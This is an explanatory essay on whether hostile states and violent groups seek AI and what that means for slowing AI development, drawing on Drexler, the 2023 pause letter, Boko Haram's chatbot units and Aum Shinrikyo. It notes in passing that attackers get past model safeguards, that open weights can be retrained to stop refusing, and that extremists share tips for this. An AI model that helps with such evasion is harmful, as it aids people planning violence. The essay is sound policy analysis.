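# Would hostile states and violent movements seek AI for war or destruction, and what does that mean for restraint in AI development?

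## What the question asks and how the argument began

Both sides of the debate over slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the threat from hostile states and terrorist groups. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that these states and groups will carry on regardless, so a country that holds back only disarms itself. Supporters often argue that companies should hold back because whatever they build will end up in those hands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on AI companies' own security analyses to report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI tools in cyberattacks. The main lines of the argument appeared long before these tools, in a 1986 book mostly about molecular machines. It reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause.

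### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and California's based theirs on the amount of computation used in training. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the state's law of September 2025 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those in later rounds of training.

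Compute means the specialised chips, and the hours on them, needed to train or run a model. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount at once, which in practice requires a large data centre. Running a finished model takes far less, so a group that could never train a frontier model may still be able to use one.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send text in and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls these closed models and gives ChatGPT in a web browser as an example. Users cannot see what happens between question and answer, but the developer can see what they ask and close their accounts.

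The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and enough code to run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter a private copy, which nobody can recall. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" from that point.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of hosted frontier models combine special training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of their rules of use. They use several safeguards because each one can fail. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past the safeguards about half the time. Published weights include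 only the safeguards trained into the model, because content screening and account closures depend on the developer's servers. Anyone who has the weights can usually retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Which actors, and hostile to whom

The phrase "hostile states and violent groups" covers at least four very different kinds of actor. A rival great power, as China is to the United States, can train advanced models of its own. It also has cities, trade and a government to lose, and it can sign a treaty. A smaller state under sanctions, such as North Korea or Iran, has intelligence services and a budget but much less access to advanced chips. An organised armed group such as Islamic State has members, money and a chain of command, but no data centres. A lone attacker may have only a laptop and an account with someone else's AI service.

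Which arguments apply depends on these differences. A worry about losing an arms race makes sense for a great power but hardly any sense for a lone attacker, who will never lead the world in AI and does not need to. Closing accounts may stop an individual but do nothing to a state that runs its own models.

"Hostile" also depends on the speaker. In this debate, a country applies the word to any state or group it thinks likely to use AI against it, and rivals see each other that way. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, cites a 2021 Georgetown University estimate that China was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, and a Pentagon request for $1.8 billion in its 2024 budget. An official in Beijing could use those numbers to argue against Chinese restraint, just as Americans argue against their own. The label is less contested for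 groups that set out to kill civilians, though governments also apply it to opponents who do not.

### What holding back can mean

Restraint covers any deliberate limit on building, releasing or spreading more capable AI. A developer can train its next model later or with less compute, so that the new capability does not yet exist, at least at that developer. It can also finish the model but delay the release, offer it only to chosen customers, or host it without publishing the weights. It can withhold its methods, so that rivals have to rediscover them. Adding safeguards to a released model is a milder form of restraint. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 only with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

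A halt in training is the strongest form of restraint, and it matters a great deal who else stops. In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops regardless of what the others do. In a mutual halt, several rivals stop, each on condition that the others do too. This requires a way to verify compliance, and it raises the question, discussed later, of whether such agreements hold in practice.

People on both sides fail to distinguish limits on training, which affect what AI systems exist, from limits on release, which affect who has them. Many people who most fear a rival's lead still want model weights kept secure.

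### From Drexler to the pause letter

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and AI systems that could design such machines far faster than people. He assumed that some government or alliance, which he called the leading force, would develop these technologies first. He asked readers in democracies to imagine that they were making its policy as "the good guys, attempting to be wise", and to consider whether they should try to stop the research.

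Drexler examined each way of stopping development. If individual scientists refuse the work, others will do it. A movement can win a ban only where the people hold power, and its greatest possible success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. The book allows that there is a case for nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it, so a disarmed population could still resist. But Drexler thought resistance would not work against an aggressor with advanced AI and assemblers.

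A verified worldwide ban looked more promising, but Drexler saw two obstacles. Computer technology leads to AI in small, profitable steps, with no natural place to stop. Software is also intangible, so no one could rule out that a laboratory, or a hacker in a basement, was close to a breakthrough. The remaining option was force, which would mean conquering nuclear-armed states and then trusting the conqueror.

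People who use this argument today tend to leave out the rest of the chapter. Drexler also rejected an all-out unilateral race, because the Soviet leadership would learn of it and might attack while it still could. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and he saw a use for activists who could win "selective, intelligently targeted delay". Using the lead partly to go slowly is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same chapter that with advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal", because no lead is comfortable if one day can decide the outcome.

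Fourteen years later Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite position. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would empower what Joy called "extreme individuals", because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

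Joy's best precedent was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons. As Joy tells it, the reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be easily copied by others, including "rogue nations or terrorist groups", so the country would be safer if it never created them. This reverses Drexler's argument by making hostile actors the reason to stop first. It is unclear how far the precedent applies to the new technologies. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, and no large industry depended on biological ones. Joy admitted that the new technologies' commercial and military uses are hard to separate, and that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

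The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in 1998 had started Joy worrying, replied that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but objected to abandoning whole fields. Many separate efforts to make things smaller were leading to nanotechnology, he argued, so no one could cancel it as a single project. Abandoning whole fields would therefore push the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have the expertise to themselves. Drexler had feared in 1986 that a repressive state would take the lead, while Kurzweil feared a clandestine group. Kurzweil's argument assumes that such a group could do the research in hiding, which is a much stronger assumption for a technology that needs a data centre.

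Kurzweil did favour what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, against building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a design in which a replicating machine must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. A hosted AI model is similar in that many people use it, but one party can refuse their requests. Kurzweil described his disagreement with Joy as one about granularity, and it does look narrower than its reputation suggests.

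The argument became public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. As written, the proposal was for a mutual halt that would leave most AI research unaffected.

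The Future of Life Institute anticipated the objection about rivals. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that very few organisations could train such models, that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. The FAQs also suggested estimating a model's power from the computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. This partly supplies the stopping line that Drexler could not find. However, the point about catching up holds only for a short pause. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Such a ban has no set end date, so a lead of a few months would not protect anyone for its duration.

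Bill Gates gave the best-remembered reply to the call for a pause. He had cofounded Microsoft, which was then racing Google to sell AI products. In April he told Reuters that he wondered who was supposed to stop and whether every country would agree to (Rigby, 2023). In May he was blunter, telling ABC News that you are probably hurting yourself "if you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else". Bove, reporting the interview, remarked that who counts as a good guy is subjective. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who had just left Google, was far more alarmed about AI than Gates. But he had refused to sign the call for a pause for a similar reason, saying that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and that checking would be very hard.

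The letter called for everyone to pause, so Gates's reply, taken literally, addressed a proposal it did not make. Hinton's version shows why the reply still matters. If nobody can verify a mutual halt, the parties that honor it may be the only ones that stop.

### The two inferences

With the slogans removed, the argument against restraint has four premises:

1. Hostile actors want powerful AI.
2. They can get it.
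3. Restraint by the leading developers would not slow them down.
4. A lead in hostile hands would be worse than the danger that restraint averts.

If all four premises hold, the leading developers should not hold back. But premises 2 and 3 are not fully independent. "Get" in premise 2 might mean build, buy, steal or download, and the leaders' restraint would slow an actor who steals or downloads their models. So the more premise 2 relies on evidence of leaks and downloads, the weaker premise 3 becomes. Premise 4 weighs one danger against another, and the second danger includes harms that involve no enemy, such as losing control of the AI systems themselves.

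The opposite inference starts from the same desire and treats the leading developers as the source of supply:

1. Hostile actors want AI that would help them do harm.
2. Many of them cannot build it, and depend on what leading developers host, publish or fail to protect.
3. Restraint by those developers would therefore delay it or keep it from them.
4. The delay is worth more than it costs in lost benefits, weaker defences and ground given up to rivals.

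If these hold, the presence of hostile actors is a reason to slow down.

Some notation shows where the two inferences conflict. If a developer first has a capability at time T, and the capability takes a further time L (the diffusion lag) to reach a given attacker, the attacker has it at T + L. Slower training makes T later, and limited release makes L longer. But there are several developers, each with its own T and L, and the attacker gets the capability at the earliest T + L among them. One developer's restraint therefore helps only if that developer would have been the attacker's first source, and only until the next source is available. The exception is when the other developers were learning from its work, because then they slow down too. For a great power that trains its own models, L is zero and T is largely under its own control. A lone attacker trains no models and depends on other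 people's. The first inference may well be right about China and the second about a lone attacker, and a policy on AI has to deal with both.

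## What violent movements have done with AI

Both inferences assume that hostile actors want AI. For violent movements, the fullest evidence comes from northeastern Nigeria, where the jihadist group Boko Haram has fought the government since 2009. The group became known worldwide in 2014, when it kidnapped 276 schoolgirls from Chibok. It split in 2016, and one of the two factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is a regional branch of Islamic State.

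Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of both factions about uses of AI that the groups keep private. The resulting report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, came out in July 2026. Earlier research had dealt mostly with propaganda, which is easy to study because the groups publish it.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The study consists of 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. ADF Magazine, the US military's magazine on African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been active in 2024.

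By their account, foreign operatives introduced the group to AI, training members on laptops with encryption software, as Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. The Decoder, an AI news site, traces the training to Islamic State and says it began in 2023. ChatGPT, the first popular chatbot, came out in November 2022, so the training began within about a year of its release.

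Both factions then set up their own AI units. Leading members gathered to watch a demonstration on a large screen, according to Juelich, whom The Decoder quotes. AI could spread this way through an armed group in a region where few people are online, because one trained operator with a laptop and a connection can ask questions for many fighters. In Chad, where Boko Haram also operates, only about 13 percent of the population used the internet in 2025.

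The models were ordinary commercial ones. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a press report circulated by MCAC, a Maryland intelligence centre, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, all from American companies, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. If one company had closed the group's accounts, the group would still have had chatbots from the others, which were based in two rival countries.

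HSToday lists the uses as weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission review. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* likewise describes AI use at every stage of military activity. The former members seem to have valued AI mainly for expert advice. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them telling Juelich in an interview, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The appeal is easy to understand, because people who handle explosives without proper training often die of their mistakes.

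One former ISWAP member recalled that the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of fighters, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. ISWAP also used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, hoping its fighters could jump over trenches. The Decoder reports that eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

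Juelich describes the group's use of AI so far as conventional, involving guns, explosives, drones and raids. But some former members said the group had earlier considered weapons meant for mass killing.

### How reliable the accounts are

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what defectors remember and choose to tell. Someone who has left an armed group may exaggerate its abilities to hold a researcher's interest, or play down their own part in its attacks. Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, told reporters that the interviews depended on building trust. Trust makes people more candid, but it doesn't make their memories more accurate.

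There are still reasons to believe the outline of these accounts. Former members of both factions described organised AI units, and they had little reason to agree on a story because the factions have fought each other since they split. The motorcycle episode is also more credible than a boast would be, since it makes the group look foolish. Outside evidence could settle more, such as the records AI companies hold of conversations with their hosted models, at least for accounts they can identify, and the laptops soldiers sometimes capture.

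Even if every account is accurate, interviews with 27 people who left and agreed to talk cannot show how common AI use was among the thousands who fought, or how much difference it made. The study does not compare units that used AI with similar units that fought without it, or estimate how the same attacks would have gone without AI.

For example, the group may have changed to smaller units because a chatbot advised it to. But commanders who lose many men in massed assaults often reach the same conclusion unaided, and the AI may have confirmed what they already suspected. A former fighter who sincerely reports that AI caused the change could therefore be wrong. To find out, a researcher would need to know when each unit gained access to AI, then compare its losses and successes before and after with those of units that gained access later. Even then, changes in the Nigerian army's own tactics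 over the same period would make the comparison difficult.

The interviews may also be out of date. If the interviewees last took part in 2024, they used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. A current model might give better advice, or might refuse more often. We can't tell from the interviews which is the case, or what either faction does with AI today.

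### Plots in Europe and North America

In countries where armed groups hold no territory, the evidence comes mostly from police and prosecutors. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack motivated by extremist beliefs, and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) begins with this case. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova wrote the analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague.

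They identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in the two regions since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Their analysis covers twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave some support. They recognised that many militants and sympathisers already use AI for propaganda, but focused on whether it plays a part in preparing violence. This makes the dataset small, but more relevant than a large collection of AI-generated propaganda would be.

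*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) compiles a separate set of cases in which plotters used AI to learn about methods, visualise their ideas and refine their plans. The two collections cover overlapping periods, so combining them would probably count some plots twice.

Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova write that AI is quickly becoming "a key feature in terrorist activities". A count of plots involving AI can support only part of that claim. Broekaert and Webber note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any consumer application before it. A tool that spreads that fast through the population also spreads among would-be attackers, so the number of plots involving AI would rise even if AI gave them no help. The same was once true of search engines. A better test would compare how often plotters with and without AI carry out an attack,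 and how much harm those attacks do.

The way cases come to light also distorts the count. A person who asks a hosted chatbot about an attack leaves a written record, on a phone or with the company, that investigators can find and prosecutors can use. Asking a friend leaves much less evidence. AI may therefore turn up in a larger share of known plots than of all plots. But investigators may never learn that an attacker used a private copy of an open-weight model and then erased it.

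An Indian case shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the agency reportedly said that the main accused had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. The accused had links to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent. ChatGPT only saved some time if the videos alone would have been enough, but otherwise it may have made the difference between a failed weapon and a working one. Only the latter counts as uplift, which charge sheets are not written to measure.

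In other cases, people used AI more as a confidant. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. He already had the weapon and needed no technical help with it. Tests of a model's technical knowledge do not measure how it might affect a person's decision to go ahead with an attack.

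Governments have few systematic figures of their own. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2025 that would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organisations use generative AI.

### Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the far right

Islamic State has the longest public record of organised interest in AI. Its Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province, has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, according to CSIS. The branch released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters after gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024, and again after an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May. Such presenters are useful to a group in hiding because no real person has to show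 a face that the police could recognise.

The Afghan branch's English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, has also encouraged readers to use AI tools. Together with the lessons in Nigeria, this suggests that the organisation treats AI as a skill to teach its branches. ICCT similarly reads the Cambridge study as evidence that jihadist groups approach generative AI strategically, by giving their affiliates training and guidelines.

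Less is documented about al-Qaeda's use of AI. CSIS cites reports that at least one group affiliated with it has offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. The Atlantic Council recounts that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch revived its English-language magazine *Inspire* in late 2023 to reach Western readers. The early 2026 edition urged those readers to acquire bomb-making materials. Cheap AI tools for translation and design suit this kind of work, but the magazine first appeared in 2010, so its purpose did not originate with AI.

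Islamic State may be keener on AI than al-Qaeda. It was already unusually good at social media a decade ago, and younger members did much of that work. But the evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody has published comparable interviews with former members of an al-Qaeda branch. Before July 2026, the public evidence about ISWAP also consisted mostly of propaganda. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, reported in November 2025 that Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah were all experimenting with language models. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had used AI mainly for propaganda but that its use in planning was growing.

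Both groups have a plausible religious reason to be cautious about AI sermons. Jihadist movements claim authority from scripture and recognised scholars, and supporters may distrust a message that a machine composed. That concern hardly applies to practical advice, such as how to repair a rifle. The former Boko Haram member whose words gave the Cambridge report its title saw no conflict between trusting God and trusting AI.

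Far-right extremists also use AI, although there is less evidence about whether they use it for planning. Juelich notes that neo-Nazis, like jihadists, use AI to make propaganda. ICCT cites research on AI-made content in accelerationist networks, whose members want to hasten society's collapse through violence, and on far-right users who share advice about getting past chatbots' safeguards. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security and counter-terrorism services in 23 European Union countries. The services most often ranked jihadist terrorism as the top threat, and treated right-wing extremism as a serious second threat that spreads through increasingly decentralised online networks.

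Such networks have no headquarters to send trainers or set up a unit. Advice travels through posts and chat groups, and each person decides alone what to do with it. So a chatbot might matter more to a far-right extremist acting alone than to a member of ISWAP, who can ask an experienced bomb-maker. CSIS similarly suggests that AI may help small actors with tasks that once required an organisation. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on far-right attackers in anything like the detail of the Nigerian interviews.

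### Efficiency or transformation

Many specialists in terrorism doubt that any of this is a new kind of threat. In their CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and they think many claims about it rest on worst-case speculation.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that most terrorist groups stay with weapons that work because they have little money and many enemies. A group that tries a new weapon and fails loses time and supplies, embarrasses itself and may expose its members to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The information that a chatbot offers is mostly online already, so the benefit is getting it faster and in a form that suits the user. Attacks also fail because the attacker panics, has never done anything similar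 or cannot organise the logistics, and better information does little to solve these problems. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent.

The record of earlier warnings gives the sceptics some support. In 2009, President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might strike with "a few key strokes". By the spring of 2026, no one had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In the intervening years, attackers in Western cities turned to knives and cars. They were early to adopt livestreaming and social media, which spread the news of an attack.

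The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin theorizes that violent groups usually adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to obtain and use, simple to carry or hide, and on sale to anyone. Broekaert and Clarke draw on her theory in writing about innovation in Islamic State. The attacker who drove into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans in 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses, a consumer product.

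By Cronin's criteria, violent groups should adopt chatbots quickly, without taking on the data centres and engineering behind them. A chatbot costs little or nothing, runs on a phone and answers questions in plain language. People often take the theory as a reason to expect little from AI because AI is an advanced technology, but chatbots are simple to use.

The field study contradicts many specialists' belief that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) set out to explain why they had adopted it relatively slowly, and found that they had mostly used it to improve what they already did. Other specialists thought jihadists either had no operational need for AI or were afraid that the authorities would monitor their accounts. The usual view of AI as a propaganda tool was based on looking at propaganda. While these specialists were writing, Boko Haram's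 factions, in one of the least connected regions in the world, were running dedicated AI units and using chatbots for raids and weapons.

The study is consistent with the claim that AI has improved existing methods without creating new ones. The fighters asked about the kinds of weapons and attacks they already used. Their one unusual experiment, with the motorcycles, killed more than twice as many fighters as it trained, which is roughly what Byman and Subrahmanian would predict for a group that departs from proven methods. Juelich's wording is also more careful than some accounts of the study. ICCT writes that the research shows how easily terrorists can bypass "all guardrails", whereas Juelich wrote that users had got around "some safeguards".

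The CSIS brief and the Cambridge study came out on the same day, 10 July 2026, so neither could respond to the other. In December, Byman introduced Juelich's article in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and security, with a note that terrorist groups were turning to AI "for far more than propaganda". This was consistent with the brief, which had listed planning and tactical help among the likely uses. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much small improvements matter.

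Small improvements from AI matter most to a group that attacks often, as Byman and Subrahmanian say. Suppose that a group mounts 200 attacks a year, half of which succeed, and that AI raises the success rate to 55 percent. The group would then carry out ten more successful attacks every year without any new weapon. For a lone attacker who makes a single attempt, the same improvement adds five percentage points to his chance of success. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that the sceptics could be right that AI has not transformed such attacks, and people in northeastern Nigeria would still have good reason to worry about how many more succeed.

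It is unclear how far the past is a guide. Groups that looked into chemical weapons or hacking usually lacked the skills, and the tools did not supply them. CSIS grants that one of AI's greatest benefits is letting people with less training do what used to require an expert. If models keep getting better at this, the record of earlier technologies becomes less reassuring. The brief recommends regular reappraisals for this reason. Most of the evidence on either side concerns models since replaced by far stronger ones.

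### Using AI and building it

In every case so far, the violent actor used a model that somebody else had trained. Boko Haram's units taught people to query commercial chatbots, and Islamic State's courses taught propagandists to use existing tools. None of these accounts describes a group that tried to train an advanced model of its own. The researchers were studying how groups use AI, so they could have missed an attempt to build it. But there is good reason to expect none, since a group in hiding could neither afford nor conceal the data centre. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely "overwhelmingly" on commercial models and free tools.

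A violent movement can also download an open-weight model and retrain it, which takes more work than asking a chatbot but costs less than training a frontier model. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 26 May 2026. Many are variants of the same few originals, so the real choice is smaller. But a group needs only one, and CSIS argues that even a mediocre programmer could turn such a model into an extremist chatbot. CSIS presents this as a possibility and names no group that has deployed one.

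A friendly government could also supply AI that a group could never build itself. Iran, for example, has capable intelligence services and long relationships with armed groups across the Middle East. CSIS thinks sponsors would keep such help limited, because they prefer attacks they can deny and would worry about what a group might do with abilities they had not foreseen.

The conduct of violent movements therefore does not support Drexler's fear that a hostile power would take the lead in AI. These movements want good tools, and they get them from companies in America and China. This fits the second inference, in which leading developers are the source of supply. But open-weight models that anyone can download have since matched the chatbots that Boko Haram's members had learned to use by 2024, so restraint by today's developers could affect only the help that future models give.

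## Which groups would want mass killing

The harm that future models could help violent movements do depends partly on how many people those movements want to kill. Boko Haram's fighters sought advice on raids from chatbots, and better advice on a raid might lead to dozens of deaths. Help with a biological weapon could lead to millions of deaths in the worst case, but only if somebody wants that outcome enough to work for it.

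### Why most armed groups set limits

Most armed groups want something that mass killing would prevent them from getting. A group that holds territory needs the people who live there. ISWAP, for example, taxes farmers and fishers around Lake Chad, and a disease that emptied their villages would cut off that revenue. A group that wants its own state or the release of prisoners needs an opponent who is willing to negotiate. Nearly every group also depends on sympathisers for money and shelter, and loses some of them when it kills people they don't want killed.

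The threat of retaliation is another reason for a group to avoid mass killing. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and drove the Taliban, who had sheltered the group, from power. A group that killed a thousand times as many people could expect almost every government to hunt it.

Most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in biological weapons capable of mass killing, according to CSIS. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that even groups seeking to kill many civilians usually want a symbolic or political effect, and that a large biological attack is too unpredictable to deliver one. They include Islamic State, which, despite its cruelty, has constituents it would not want to infect.

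This argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. A nerve agent kills people near the place of release, so a group can aim it at its enemies, but a contagious disease may spread to the group's own families. An armed group could therefore rule out starting an epidemic and still want a nuclear bomb.

### Groups with fewer reasons to stop

An apocalyptic sect expects the present world to end soon, so it has little reason to negotiate or protect its reputation. Some jihadist networks attack countries far from their own supporters, and their members expect a reward after death. Accelerationists want society to collapse, but many have a reason to limit the killing, because they want a particular race or nation to inherit what is left and an epidemic would also kill members of that group.

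People who want to end humanity, whom writers on catastrophic risk call omnicidal, have no reason to spare anyone. Few have ever acted on this aim, and those who did used ordinary methods. In May 2025 a man who believed that people should not be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. He objected to human life in general, but he chose a single building for what it symbolized, much as a political terrorist would.

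The FBI now uses the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society and a wish to bring it down through indiscriminate chaos. CSIS considers such individuals, along with cults, a bigger mass-casualty weapons threat than conventional terrorist groups because they have no constituents to protect. But the category is defined by motive, so we cannot tell from its size how many people would spend months trying to kill thousands of strangers.

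### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, as well as money and scientists. Much of what is known about its weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, drew on it for a shorter account, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which calls the sect's biological weapons programme the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a state.

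Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. Since they expected to survive, they were not strictly omnicidal.

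The sect's violence grew in steps. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members then killed the follower's best friend, who wanted to leave. Later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The sect turned to mass killing after it spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. By then the inner circle had committed crimes together, which made it hard for anyone to back out.

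Many of the weapons Aum wanted were science fiction. Members visited an archive of Nikola Tesla's papers to read about earthquake machines, and took an interest in mirrors floating in space that would concentrate the sun's rays. The sect also bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons, and acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

The sect did make sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto in an attempt to kill judges hearing a case against the sect, and eight people died. On 20 March 1995 they released it on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush. Fourteen people died, the last of them many years later. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the number of injured at more than 5,500. Asahara ordered the subway attack partly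 to disrupt a police investigation. So even a sect that believed in hastening the end of the world used sarin for fairly practical purposes.

The death toll was also low for the effort involved. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he had built with one accomplice.

Aum's biological weapons were less successful. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a *New York Times* investigation that counted at least nine attempted biological attacks, all of which failed. Bleek thinks they most likely failed because the sect never had a dangerous strain of either of the two bacteria it seriously worked with, and that several later obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. Asahara concluded instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

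Part of the trouble was inexperience. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained in virology at Kyoto University but had little practice with bacteria. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, said such work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe. CNAS, the Washington think tank behind the project, republished the news report that quotes him, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

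Organisational problems hindered the sect's weapons programmes as much as scientific ones did. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the nuclear and chemical programmes, blame unchecked fantasy, the limits imposed by the sect's ideology, and a capricious leadership. Japanese police were "remarkably lax", according to the study as quoted by CNAS, but they still disrupted the work. When they arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

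A good chatbot might well have supplied some of the know-how Aum lacked, which is what worries people who study AI and biology. But that might not have rescued the programme, because Aum also ignored evidence that its poison did not work. The mice that members tested it on were unharmed, and another member who fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned did not get ill. The sect still sprayed it near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. A more patient group with the same scientists might have come closer to succeeding, with or without AI.

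Aum was not simply incompetent, since it kept returning to biological weapons for years after its first failures. When its neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of these attempts, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda tried seriously to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but mostly failed. The fullest public chronology of such attempts is *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* by Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led American efforts after September 2001 to find out what the group had. According to the Deccan Herald, the January 2010 report portrays al-Qaeda's leaders as pursuing several routes at once and willing to wait years for weapons that could cause widespread casualties. Mowatt-Larssen argued that they could easily have carried out a small attack with crude materials,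 and took the absence of one as a sign that they wanted something bigger.

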